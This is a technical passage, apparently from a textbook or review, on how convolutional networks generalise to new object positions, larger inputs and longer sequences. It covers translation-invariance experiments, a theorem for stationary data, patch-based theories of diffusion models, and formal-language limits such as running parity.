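A convolutional network can also fail on inputs of its training size if objects appear in new positions. Kauderer-Abrams trained five small architectures on 50,000 centred digits, and again on an equally large set made of four shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits. The test shifted a digit by up to 10 pixels in each direction and measured how much the output changed, as a fraction of the typical distance between outputs for different digits. Every network trained on shifted copies was less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred digits, even when the first had one convolutional layer and no pooling and the second had two convolutional and two pooling layers.

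Kauderer-Abrams concluded that architecture was secondary to the training data. But the experiment varied the number of layers and the filter size, while every network kept a dense output stage, which ties the answer to position. An exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses a convolutional network with global max pooling instead. The network had to tell a plus sign from a circle in a 16 by 16 image, and it was 100% accurate at positions absent from training.

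Biscione and Bowers (2021) ran the most thorough test on standard image networks in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*. They shrank each item to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it at the middle of the left edge of a black 224 by 224 canvas. After training each network on items in that one place, they tested it on the same items anywhere on the canvas. They reused the training items so that only the change of position could cause a failure. The test used five sets of ten classes each: digits, Japanese characters, clothing, rendered 3D objects, and unfamiliar objects, with one object per class and a single picture of each.

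The seven networks were AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and four versions of VGG16, a 16-layer network that ends in dense layers. One VGG16 was standard, and the other three had batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training. One of these three also used Zhang's blurred pooling, and another used the full convolution that Kayhan and van Gemert recommended. All seven networks reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained position.

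Most networks trained from random weights failed to recognise objects away from the trained position. AlexNet and the standard VGG16 were at chance on all five datasets, and accuracy typically fell sharply when objects moved a short distance. Batch normalisation helped a little. Blurring and full convolution also helped a little, mainly on digits and Japanese characters. Only DenseNet-121 had high accuracy on most of the datasets.

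### Why this does not contradict equivariance

VGG16 reduces the canvas to a final map of 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a step of 32 pixels. If its convolutional layers were perfectly equivariant, moving an item 96 pixels to the right would move its response three cells to the right and leave the values unchanged. But this equivariance does not extend to the dense layers. As in the small feature map above, the dense weights for the new cells would have learned nothing about the items, because those cells held only the response to a black background during training.

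Global average pooling should therefore let VGG16 recognise objects at untrained positions, and it did. With pooling in place of the flattened map, VGG16 trained from random weights reached 98% accuracy across the canvas, with or without batch normalisation.

ResNet-50's failure is harder to explain, since the network has global average pooling as standard. Its accuracy formed a checkerboard across the canvas, a pattern that Biscione and Bowers link to downsampling, though they call the failure unexplained. The amount of downsampling can't fully explain the failure, because VGG16 shrinks the image just as much. The method of downsampling may matter more. VGG16 takes the maximum of each 2 by 2 block, so every position can contribute, whereas ResNet-50 contains 1 by 1 filters that move two pixels at a time and skip three positions out of four.

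This would also fit the success of DenseNet-121, which ends in global average pooling and downsamples mostly by averaging 2 by 2 blocks. Biscione and Bowers instead suggest that it succeeds because each layer has access to earlier layers and to the input image. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

Pooling also cannot remove position information that the padding has already encoded in the channels. Islam and colleagues got the same perfect location scores with padding that mirrored or repeated the border pixels as with zero padding.

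### People and pretrained networks

Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020), in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, ran a similar test on people. Across several experiments, 70 participants learned to sort 24 unfamiliar 3D objects into two categories while an eye tracker made sure they looked at a fixed point. In the hardest version, the objects appeared only 9 degrees to one side of that point during training and 9 degrees to the other side in the test, a shift of 3.6 times their 5-degree width. Participants were right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

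VGG16 learned the same objects, each 40 pixels wide, at one position and was tested on shifts of up to 160 pixels. Starting from random weights, it did well only near the trained position. With global average pooling, it was perfect at every position. A standard VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet fell from about 100% accuracy at the trained position to about 85% at the largest shifts, the closest match to the human results.

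Standard ImageNet training crops the pictures at random, so the network sees objects all over the frame. Blything and colleagues point out that people have also had long practice at seeing things in many places. The comparison shows that a network with a dense output stage can learn to recognise objects at untrained positions, but not that people and networks do so in the same way.

Biscione and Bowers also found that ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy at untrained positions in all seven of their networks, even though photographs have little in common with digits or line-like characters. For VGG16 on 26 classes of handwritten letters, accuracy across the canvas was 84% with pretraining and 5% without, close to chance (3.8%).

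Pretraining on much simpler pictures can also teach a network to recognise objects at untrained positions. A VGG16 that was pretrained on letters all over the canvas, and then learned digits in one place, recognised 96.8% of digits across the canvas. Pretraining on complex items prepared a network for simple ones, but pretraining on ten unfamiliar objects, with a single picture of each, prepared it poorly for any other items.

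One possible mechanism is that pretraining makes the layers below the final one produce nearly the same values wherever an item is. The final layer can then learn a new item in one place and recognise it in all of them. Biscione and Bowers tested whether the values really agree with an invariance score,

I = (T − U) / (1 − U),

where T is the average similarity between the network's internal responses to an item and to its shifted copy, and U is the same average for pairs of different items. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.6, the score is 0.75. Subtracting U matters because a network that responds identically to everything would otherwise look perfectly invariant.

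Before training, the score was below 0.2 in almost all cases. After training on items placed all over the canvas, the score was close to 1 for those items and averaged 0.83 for sets the network had never seen.

### Losing the ability, and failing to acquire it

Learned invariance can also disappear. Networks that had reached at least 95% accuracy on 3D objects all over the canvas were trained further on the same kind of objects at a single position. Their accuracy on the full canvas then fell to 79.56%, and their invariance score fell as well. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. All the weights were free to change in the second round, and the training did not penalise the network for responding differently to objects at other positions. Further training cannot remove invariance that the architecture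 guarantees.

They also varied what a standard VGG16 saw in its first round of training, using handwritten letters:

| Training | Recognition at untrained positions |
| --- | --- |
| 18 letters, two in each ninth of the canvas | Failed: each letter only in its own area |
| All letters, everywhere except the upper right quarter | Partial: perfect for a few letters, such as E and Z |
| A to S outside the upper right quarter, T to Z inside it | Failed: letters only where they had appeared |
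| 1, 10, 20 or 25 letters everywhere, the rest only in the upper right quarter | Failed for the rest |

In the first row, training covered the whole canvas and left no weights in the dense layer untrained. The network still failed because no letter moved far. When it then learned digits in one place, it failed on those at other positions too. Individual items therefore have to move across the canvas during training, and covering the canvas is not enough.

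In the last row, the network had seen 25 letters everywhere and still did not recognise the remaining letter outside its quarter. Perin and Deny found the same pattern with rotated digits, where seeing nine digits at every angle taught the networks little about the tenth. But a network first trained on letters everywhere could then learn digits in one place and recognise them across the canvas. The likely reason for the difference is that in joint training "Z" is always the wrong answer outside the upper right quarter, so every example there pushes the network away from that answer. When the network learns digits afterwards in one place, there are no examples elsewhere to create this pressure.

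### Replacing the output stage of a trained network

The experiments above trained whole networks, so the output stage and the filters changed together. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, kept the filters of a pretrained VGG-16 fixed and trained only new output stages, on 160 ImageNet categories. The version with a flattened map had 5,243,040 trainable weights, which matches a final map of 8 by 8 positions and 512 channels (8 × 8 × 512 × 160, plus one constant per category). Global average pooling reduces the 64 positions to one, which gives 82,080 weights (512 × 160, plus the constants).

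They then moved each picture by up to 50 pixels. To avoid black borders, they tiled the picture into a larger mosaic and cut out a shifted window.

| Output stage | Average accuracy over all shifts | Average drop from the centred picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattened final map | 64% | 9 points |
| Global average of the final map | 66.4% | 6 points |
| Global averages from several depths | 63.6% | 5 points |
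| Averages from several depths plus a flattened map | 67% | 9 points |

In the control in the last row, adding averages while keeping the flattened map did not improve stability, even though the network could have relied on the averages alone. Improving stability therefore requires removing the dense weights on the flattened map.

Pooling removed less than half of the drop in accuracy, whereas VGG16 recovered almost completely on black canvases. In a small test on digits, accuracy recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size, so part of the remaining drop comes from downsampling.

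## Training on small inputs and running on larger ones

Much of the difficulty with image size in the last section came from the output stage, which has to turn a feature map of any size into one answer. Many tasks don't need that step because they call for an answer at every position, such as a corrected value for each pixel or a speaker for each moment of a recording. A convolutional network for such a task produces more outputs when the input grows. Whether the extra outputs are right depends on the patches in the larger input.

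### The patch argument

Suppose a convolutional network labels each position in a row of numbers, with a receptive field of nine positions. It trains on rows of 64 numbers and mislabels 2% of the positions in new rows of that length. In a row of 6,400, the label at position 3,000 still depends on only nine numbers, and the network applies the same function to them. If each combination of nine-number patch and correct label is as common in long rows as in short ones, the network also mislabels 2% of the positions in long rows.

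The error rate per position stays the same on longer rows, so the number of mistakes per row grows with length. A short row contains 1.3 mistakes on average and a long one contains 128. If the mistakes are independent, 27% of short rows are entirely correct, but almost no long rows are. A task that requires every position to be right therefore gets harder with length, even if the patches stay the same.

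When the right label also depends on numbers outside the patch, the effect depends on where the short rows come from. If they are pieces of long rows and keep their original labels, the distant numbers already cause mistakes at length 64, and these mistakes are just as frequent at length 6,400. But if the short rows are complete small problems, they cannot contain a dependence across 500 positions, which may be common in long rows. The error on short rows then doesn't predict the error on long ones, and the argument works only if the right answer is local.

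### A theorem for stationary data

Owerko, Kanatsoulis and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks in Stationary Learning Tasks*, turned the patch argument into a theorem. They assume that the input and the correct output are jointly stationary, meaning that shifting both by the same amount doesn't change their joint statistics. Rain falling evenly on an endless plain fits this assumption, but portrait photographs with the face always in the middle do not.

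In training, the network receives a window of the input of width A, with zeros outside it, and the score covers an output window of width B, which is no wider than A. Let E(small) be the expected squared error per unit of output in this window, and E(large) the same quantity when the network runs on an unlimited input. The bound is

E(large) ≤ E(small) + M·C + 2√(E(small)·M·C),

C = (H²/B^d) · max(0, (B + LK)^d − A^d),

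with these symbols:

- d is the number of dimensions, 1 for sound and 2 for images.
- L is the number of layers and K is the width of each filter.
- M is the average of the squared input values.
- H measures how much the network can amplify its input. For each layer, add up the absolute values of the filter's weights, then multiply the sums together. A layer with the filter (1, 2, 1) contributes a factor of 4.

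The published formula has no 2 in front of the square root, but the algebra requires one. The difference does not matter when C is zero.

The proof starts by cutting the unlimited output into blocks of width B. The network commutes with shifts and the data are stationary, so its error is stationary too, and every block has the same expected error. The error at large scale therefore equals the error on a single block, provided the network receives all the input around that block.

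In training, the network receives only the window of width A. An output block of width B depends on a stretch of input of width B + LK, because each of the L layers widens the dependence by K. If A is less than B + LK, zeros replace the part of the stretch outside the window. Each layer can multiply the resulting difference by at most the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and common nonlinear functions such as ReLU can't enlarge it. After L layers, the difference is at most H times the size of the missing input. Squaring this difference and averaging over the block gives M·C. The square-root term appears because the two errors are added before squaring.

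For blocks of B = 64 and five layers of width 5, the output depends on 64 + 25 = 89 inputs:

| Width A of the training input | C in one dimension | C in two dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.39 H² | 0.93 H² |
| 80 | 0.14 H² | 0.37 H² |
| 89 | 0 | 0 |

With 89 real inputs, the error on an unlimited signal is no larger than the error on the small window. The theorem treats positions as continuous, so this number is slightly higher than necessary. On a grid, each layer adds K−1 positions instead of K, so 84 inputs are enough.

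When C is not zero, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Five layers with the filter (1, 2, 1) give H = 1,024, so H² is about a million, and the bound allows a very large error even if the actual error is small. The theorem's practical use is as a reason to compute the training loss only at positions whose whole receptive field lies inside the input. The theorem also concerns expected error, so it does not help with overfitting. A network that overfits its small training examples still has a large E(small).

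### Tracking targets and placing relays

Owerko and colleagues tried this on target tracking, in which sensors report the distance and direction of moving targets. Each sensor misses 5% of the targets in range and adds about 40 false reports per second, and the tracker has to estimate the number of targets and their positions. They drew the last 20 rounds of reports as images and trained a convolutional network to output an image with a bright spot at each target.

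Training used 10,000 simulations of a square 1 km wide with about ten targets. Sensors up to 2 km away can report targets inside the square, so the simulations included a margin of 2 km on every side. Without the margin, the simulations would have left out sensors outside the square, and the data would not have been stationary.

The tests used squares from 1 to 5 km wide with the same density of targets and sensors. The network's squared error per pixel did not grow with the area. A second score, the typical distance between estimated and true target positions with a penalty for missing or surplus targets, improved from 215 metres on 1 square kilometre to 152 metres on 25 square kilometres. Two leading conventional trackers were about as good as the network on the smallest square but got worse on larger ones, and they needed too much computation to run on squares wider than 3 km.

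The theorem does not guarantee a result this good, because the network used padding. The network had three layers that halve the resolution and three that restore it, all with filters of width 9, so one output could depend on a region about 113 pixels wide. The training images were 128 pixels wide, so padding could affect all but roughly the central 16 by 16 outputs. At 5 km, about two thirds of the outputs were too far from the edges for padding to affect them.

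The theorem does not strictly cover this network, because downsampling by a factor of 8 leaves it equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 8 pixels. The proof still works because it shifts the data only by whole blocks of 128 pixels, and 128 is a multiple of 8.

The second task was to place radio relays so that a scattered team can stay in contact. An exact optimiser takes 30 seconds for 20 agents (team members and relays together) and, by extrapolation, would take about 133 hours for 600. An earlier study had trained a convolutional network to imitate the optimiser on squares 320 metres wide with two to six team members. Owerko, Kanatsoulis and Ribeiro (2023), in *Solving Large-scale Spatial Problems with Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran that network on larger squares without further training. They measured the average transmission power per link in the lowest-power radio network that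 connects everyone.

| Width of square | Team members | Relays per team member | Power per link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 320 m (as in training) | 5 | 2.5 | 16.60 mW |
| 640 m | 20 | 3.4 | 18.30 mW |
| 960 m | 45 | 3.7 | 18.27 mW |
| 1,280 m | 80 | 3.9 | 18.48 mW |
| 1,600 m | 125 | 4.0 | 18.03 mW |

Power rose by 10% at the first doubling of the width and then levelled off, while the number of relays per team member rose by more than half. A likely reason is that the training squares were complete small problems. In a team of five, nearly everyone is close to the edge, with nobody further out to connect to. Most people in a large square have neighbours on all sides, which was rare in training. Once most of the area is interior, making the square larger changes little.

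The optimiser was too slow to provide a comparison on the larger squares, so the experiment shows that the quality of the network's layouts is stable, but not how close they are to the best ones.

### Longer recordings

Both of those tasks came from simulations. *Generalization Challenges for Neural Architectures in Audio Source Separation* (Mobin, Cheung and Olshausen, 2018) tested length extrapolation on recorded speech. The network receives a recording of two people talking at once and assigns each moment and frequency to one of them. It has 13 layers with filters of width 3, most of them dilated, meaning that there are gaps between the filter's weights. Dilation widens the receptive field without adding weights, and the receptive field of this network is 255 time steps, or about 2 seconds.

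The convolutional network was trained on clips of about 3 seconds and tested on 80-second recordings, and its separation quality held up throughout. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, was expected to build up errors in that memory on long recordings. But it also kept its quality over the 80 seconds, and it recovered quickly from a burst of white noise in the middle of a recording.

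Mobin and colleagues suggest that the training data explain this. Each training clip started at a random moment in a recording, so the recurrent network had to work with or without information from the past, and it may have learned to use only recent input. If so, it learned roughly the same limit that the convolutional network has by design. Both networks also share weights over time, since a recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step. The convolutional network was no better at extrapolating to longer inputs, though it did slightly better on ordinary test clips despite having a tenth as many parameters.

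Changing the kind of patch reduced quality far more than changing the input's length. When the researchers played speech through loudspeakers in a room and recorded it with a laptop, the convolutional network's quality score fell by 7.5 decibels, from about 11. Echoes and the microphone alter every patch, so the patches no longer resemble those in training, which is the main condition of the argument.

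### A receptive field wider than the canvas

The patch argument also fails if the receptive field is so wide that the patches include the border. Gordon, Bruinsma and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, observed this in networks that fill in missing data. Given a few known pixels, their model predicts all the others, with an uncertainty for each. Its convolutional network takes one channel that holds the known values and another that marks their positions, which distinguishes a known zero from a missing value.

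The model was trained on single digits in the centre of a black canvas 56 pixels wide, and tested on the same canvas with two digits in arbitrary places. It was scored by log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the true pixels.

| Model | Score on two moved digits |
| --- | --- |
| Convolutional, receptive field of 15 pixels | 1.18 |
| Convolutional, receptive field of 129 pixels | 0.86 |
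| Attention-based | −0.83 |

The attention-based model, which takes pixel coordinates as inputs, tended to predict a blurry digit in the centre regardless of the known pixels. The larger convolutional network, which has a wider receptive field, scored better on ordinary digit images (1.27 against 1.21), where the digit is always central, but worse on new layouts. Gordon and colleagues think it learned that digits are central because the zero padding provided information about each pixel's distance from the edge. Circular padding, which hides the edge, helped to prevent the loss on new layouts as the receptive field grew, which supports their explanation.

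The canvas stayed the same size in that test. Gordon and colleagues give only one example with a larger canvas. They trained on portraits of 218 by 178 pixels and applied the model to a group photograph of 337 by 599 with 95% of its pixels removed. The reconstruction looks reasonable, but one picture without a score is weak evidence. In one dimension, they trained a convolutional model and an attention-based model on points between −2 and 2, then supplied data outside that range. Only the convolutional model's predictions stayed sensible.

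### New pictures from old patches

Locality and weight sharing also explain why some image generators can produce new pictures. A diffusion model learns to estimate a clean picture from a copy with random noise added. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

For a finite training set, the best possible estimate has an exact formula. It is an average of the training images, where the weight of training image φ is proportional to

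exp(−‖x − aφ‖² / 2v).

Here x is the noisy picture, a is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the original, v is the variance of the noise, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared pixel differences. Suppose the squared distance to one training image is 10 and to another is 12. At v = 10, the weights are 52% and 48%. At v = 0.1, the first weight is 22,000 times the second. As the noise falls, one training image gets nearly all the weight, and every step towards it increases its weight relative to the others. A generator that learned its training task perfectly would therefore return only training images.

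*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, derives the best estimate for a generator that has to be equivariant, local or both:

- With equivariance alone, the average also runs over every shifted copy of the training images. The generator returns a training image, possibly in a new position.
- With locality alone, each pixel has its own weights, which depend on the patch around it. The formula compares this patch with the patches at the same place in the training images, so distant pixels can settle on different training images.
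- With both, the formula compares the patch with training patches from every position.

Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges under either of the local formulas, each pixel of the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches that pixel's surroundings. The image is therefore a mosaic whose neighbouring pieces must be consistent with each other.

One illustration uses a training set of one black image and one white image. A one-dimensional version has two training rows, one all 0s and one all 1s, and uses patches of width 3 with wrap-around edges. Each number in a generated row must then equal the majority of the window centred on it, so no 0 or 1 can appear without a matching neighbour. Of the 256 possible rows of length 8, 46 meet this condition, whereas a generator without the constraints could return only the two training rows. The same rule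 applies to rows of length 16, of which 2,206 meet it.

The theory thus predicts what a local generator does on a canvas larger than its training images. Kamb and Ganguli did not test that. They compared the formula with trained networks on pictures 32 pixels wide, starting both from the same noise. The table gives the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, for an eight-layer ResNet with a receptive field of 17 pixels:

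| Training images | Local and equivariant formula | Formula without constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The close match is remarkable because the formula predicts individual pictures and involves no training. Its one adjustable part is the patch size at each step, which Kamb and Ganguli set by comparing the formula with the trained networks. Patches start large and shrink to 3 by 3 pixels at the end, and the theory does not explain why those sizes match the networks best.

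U-Nets with a receptive field wider than the image matched the formula slightly less well, at 0.85 to 0.93. For faces, the version of the formula that only uses patches from the same place in the training images gave a better prediction (0.90 against 0.85). The eyes and mouth are always in similar places in that collection, so position is informative. The U-Net can infer position from the image border, much as Gordon and colleagues suspected their large network did.

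The small patches at the end also explain why generators trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, a mistake the formula reproduced. At that stage, the network cannot coordinate pixels more than a few positions apart to produce the right number of legs. Many generators add attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture. The formula still predicted the output of one such network on CIFAR-10 with a median r² of 0.77, though the network often produced a more coherent object where the formula produced a mosaic.

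### Restoring damaged images

*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to networks that repair noisy pictures, blurred pictures, pictures with a missing square in the middle, and medical scans with only a quarter of the usual measurements. The best local and equivariant estimate of a pixel is a weighted average of the pixels in the training images, and the weights depend on how well the surrounding patches match.

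The researchers trained three kinds of network, all modified to be exactly local and equivariant. The networks' outputs agreed with the formula to about 25 decibels or better on all three kinds of damaged picture, a typical difference of under 6% of the brightness range. For the scans, they agreed to at least 28.6 decibels on test images. The three architectures also gave outputs similar to each other. So for these tasks, locality, equivariance and the training data determine most of what a network does, and the details of its architecture matter little.

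The formula also helps explain why such networks work on unfamiliar pictures. A training set of 10,000 small photographs contains only 10,000 whole images, each a list of 3,072 numbers, but about 10 million 5 by 5 patches, each a list of 75 numbers. A new photograph may consist of familiar patches even if it resembles none of the training images. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by training on faces and testing on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. With heavy noise, the network and the formula agreed closely. With light noise they agreed less well, because fine details then matter more and some patches had no close match among the faces.

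They trained separate networks on pictures 64 and 128 pixels wide. These experiments, like the tests of the image generators, support the patch account but do not test transfer to larger inputs.

### What general theories of size generalisation require

Like convolutional networks, networks for sets (unordered collections) and graphs (points joined by links) accept inputs of any size. Most of the general theory concerns these set and graph networks. In 2025, Levin and colleagues published a framework covering both, with bounds on the error at sizes the models were not trained on. The bounds require the tasks at different sizes to be versions of one consistent rule, and they get weaker as the space of possible inputs becomes more complex.

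Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, asked how many training examples of one size a learner needs to be accurate at every larger size. They describe the rule to be learned as a weighted sum of patterns. For a set of numbers, the patterns might include the average of the elements, the average of their squares and the average product of two elements. The weights have to be the same at every size. If the weights for sets of 10,000 elements were unrelated to those for sets of 10, training on the small sets would give the learner no information about the large ones.

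Even under this strong assumption, learning for all sizes can take a very large number of examples. The order of a pattern is the number of element values it multiplies together, so the average of the squares has order 2. For sets of numbers there are 139 patterns up to order 10, 2,714 up to order 20 and 215,308 up to order 40. A learner needs roughly as many examples as it has weights to estimate, one per pattern. Suppose the error from ignoring patterns above order k shrinks like 1/k. Halving the error by going from order 10 to 20 then takes about 20 times as many examples, and halving it again by going from order 20 to 40 takes about 80 times as many as order 20 did.

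If the contribution of the higher orders shrinks like a power of k, the error across sizes falls only like a power of log n, where n is the number of examples. For inputs of one fixed size, the same condition makes the error fall like a power of n, because the number of patterns grows much more slowly with the order. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no learning method can avoid this gap. The gap disappears if the contribution of the higher orders shrinks exponentially and faster than the number of patterns grows.

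These results do not cover convolutional networks, whose symmetry is under shifts of the input rather than reorderings. But Tahmasebi and Weber's natural cases of exponential decay include functions on graphs that depend only on local neighbourhoods, which fits the patch argument. A convolutional network with a fixed receptive field has to learn a function of one patch, and that function does not get more complicated as the input grows. In the theorem for stationary data, larger inputs therefore need no extra training examples, as long as the patches and their correct answers have the same statistics as in training.

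## Tasks whose dependencies outrun the receptive field

The patch argument requires the correct output at each position to depend only on nearby inputs. Running parity violates this condition. The input is a string of bits, and each output is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 otherwise, so 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Because each output depends on every earlier bit, a network with a fixed receptive field can be perfect on short strings but no better than chance at most positions in a long one.

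### Running parity with a window of 32 bits

Suppose each output depends on its own bit and the 31 before it. Each of the first 32 outputs receives all the bits that determine its correct value, so the network can get them all right. Output 40 does not receive bits 0 to 8. Flipping bit 0 in any string therefore leaves the network's answer at output 40 unchanged but switches the correct answer, so the network is right on exactly one of the two strings. All strings pair up in this way, so on random bits output 40 is right half the time, as is every other output from 32 onwards.

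For a string of n ≥ 32 bits, the best possible accuracy per bit is (32 + (n − 32)/2)/n = ½ + 16/n.

| Length of string | Best accuracy per bit |
| --- | --- |
| 32 | 100% |
| 64 | 75% |
| 512 | 53.1% |
| 4,096 | 50.4% |

This argument holds for any weights, so more training, more examples, more channels or training on strings of 512 bits cannot raise the numbers in the table. Raising them requires a wider receptive field. An ordinary layer with a filter of width 2 adds one position to the receptive field, so a 32-bit window takes 31 layers and a 512-bit window takes 511.

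Parity is the harshest case because a single unseen bit reduces accuracy to chance. Deciding whether a 1 has appeared yet also depends on the whole past, but on random bits a network with a window of 32 can go wrong only when the window is all zeros, which happens about once in four billion windows. The network would still fail on a 1 followed by a long run of zeros, but a test on random strings would almost never include one.

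### Strictly local languages and the string with exactly one b

Theorists study such limits with formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of bits with an odd number of ones. It is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can tell whether any string belongs to it by reading the string once, symbol by symbol. The example is regular because the machine needs only two states, one for an odd number of ones so far and one for an even number.

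Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, examines which languages a small convolutional network can recognise. The network has one convolutional layer with windows of 2k+1 symbols. After global max pooling, a final unit accepts or rejects the string according to a weighted sum of the filters' maxima. Merrill multiplies all the weights by an increasingly large number, which pushes each filter's output towards +1 or −1 and makes the network behave like a discrete machine. In this limit, it can recognise every strictly local language but no non-regular language.

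A strictly local language is defined by a list of allowed windows, all of the same width. A string belongs to the language if all of its windows are on the list, with the marker # filling the positions before its start and after its end. For example, the rule "no two adjacent b's" allows every window of three symbols except #bb, abb, bbb, bba and bb#.

Merrill's construction gives each forbidden window its own filter, which outputs 1 on a match and −1 otherwise. The final unit takes each filter's maximum over the string, multiplies it by −1, adds up the results and subtracts 4.5, which is 0.5 less than the number of filters (five). If no forbidden window occurs, the result is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, and the network accepts. A single match gives 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and the network rejects. This works for strings of any length, so a network with the right filters for one of these languages extrapolates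 to longer strings. Linguists have proposed strictly local rules as a model of which sound sequences a language permits, and Merrill suggests that this may be why convolutional networks do well on the spelling of words.

The language a\*ba\* contains the strings with any number of as and exactly one b. It is regular, but the network cannot recognise it. With windows of three, compare these two strings:

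- aabaaaaaaa, which has one b
- aabaaaabaa, which has two

Both strings contain the windows #aa, aab, aba, baa, aaa and aa#, and no others. A maximum over positions depends only on which windows occur, not on how often, so every filter has the same maximum on both strings and the network must accept both or reject both. The same argument applies to wider windows if the two bs are further apart.

Ackerman and Cybenko (2020), in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, knew of no such results for deep convolutional networks, though they doubted that more layers would add much. For this language, the result extends easily to deep networks. The output of a fixed-depth stack that ends in global max pooling still depends only on which windows occur, with the receptive field as the window width, so the stack also fails when two bs are far enough apart. Sum pooling would avoid the problem,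 because a filter that detects b would total 1 on the string with one b and 2 on the string with two, and an extra layer could then test for a total of exactly 1.

Trained networks can exceed some of Merrill's other limits in practice. In theory, a simple recurrent network has a fixed number of states and cannot count. Yet when Merrill trained one on strings with n a's, n b's and a final c, for n up to 1,000, it placed the c correctly for n above 2,000. It used fine differences between values that the theory rounds away, and it failed once Merrill added a little noise. A network cannot get around the a\*ba\* limit this way, because the two sets of maxima are equal for any weights.

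### Scores on the Chomsky hierarchy tasks

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, and higher levels need a stack or a tape. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, 2022) used it to choose 15 tasks. They trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Their convolutional baseline had five layers of 32 channels, with filter widths of 3, 5, 7 or 11. For each task they report the best of 120 runs, covering the four widths, three learning rates and ten random starts.

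| Task | Guessing | Convolutional | Simple recurrent | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of the string | 50% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 52.0% |
| Do the first and last symbols match? | 50% | 50.1% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 20% | 20.1% | 100.0% | 24.2% |
| Position after moves round a cycle of five | 20% | 20.1% | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | 20% | 31.2% | 41.3% | 32.5% |
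| Solve an equation modulo 5 | 20% | 20.1% | 51.0% | 25.7% |
| Carry out stack commands | 50% | 52.4% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Reverse a string | 50% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| Sort symbols of five kinds | 20% | 29.1% | 27.9% | 91.9% |

The convolutional network scored between 49.8% and 51.0% on the other six tasks, which include copying a string twice and adding binary numbers. This is about what guessing would give (50%). The recurrent network solved the first four tasks in the table, all of which are regular. It needs only one bit of memory for parity.

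The receptive field explains the scores more directly than Merrill's theory, which Delétang and colleagues say the result confirms. Merrill's theorem covers a single layer with max pooling, but this network had five layers. With a width of 11, those layers together cover 51 positions, and nearly all the test strings are longer. The matching task is a clear example because it needs only two symbols, but they are at opposite ends of the string.

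The slightly better score on reversing strings also fits. The first output copies the input symbol immediately before it, and the distance to the copied symbol grows by two with each later output. If the windows are centred, they reach 25 places back, which is enough for the first 13 outputs. A network that got those right and guessed the rest would average 53.6% over the test lengths, close to the actual score of 53.0%.

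Bansal and colleagues had found near-perfect length extrapolation on running parity with purely convolutional networks. Delétang and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, because those networks apply more layers to longer strings.

All these tasks require an output string or a class. Delétang and colleagues avoided training networks to accept or reject strings because no general method produces a sufficient set of strings to reject. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) proposed a way to train networks on this task and criticised the earlier set-up. It tested recurrent networks and transformers on 18 languages, but no convolutional networks. The networks extrapolated perfectly to longer strings only on regular languages and one language defined by a majority.

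### Dilated filters

Dilated filters, with their gaps between the weights, let a network cover long distances with few layers. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, used filters that look only backwards. With width K and dilation d, the output at position s is

w(0)·x(s) + w(1)·x(s−d) + … + w(K−1)·x(s−(K−1)d),

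so the layer looks back (K−1)d places. They doubled the dilation from layer to layer. The receptive field of L such layers is then

1 + (K−1)(2^L − 1).

Five convolutional layers of width 2, with dilations 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, cover 32 positions, which would take 31 layers without dilation. Nine layers, with the dilation doubling each time, cover 512 positions and can compute running parity over that range. Layer 1 computes |x(i) − x(i−1)|, the parity of two neighbouring bits. Layer 2 applies the same operation to two of those results two places apart, which gives the parity of four bits, and by layer 9 the result covers 512 bits. On a string of 1,024 random bits, this network's accuracy would fall to 75%, because it could only guess the outputs at the last 512 positions.

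The drawback of the gaps is that each of the 32 inputs reaches the top of the five-layer dilated network by only one path, whereas the inputs in the middle of the 31-layer network have about 300 million paths each. Romero, Kuzina and colleagues (2021), in *CKConv*, point out that it is hard to tell how much processing such a sparse network applies to each input.

Bai and colleagues tested memory with a copying task, in which a network reads ten random digits from 1 to 8, then a long row of zeros, and must then repeat the ten digits. Their dilated network reached 100% accuracy at every length they tried. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, fell below 20% before the row was 50 zeros long. Guessing gives 12.5%. But the researchers chose the depth, and sometimes the filter width, so that the receptive field covered the context each task needed. The test shows that dilated networks can learn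 long dependencies when their designer knows the length in advance. Bai and colleagues warn that a network built for short memory may do poorly on a new task that needs a longer one.

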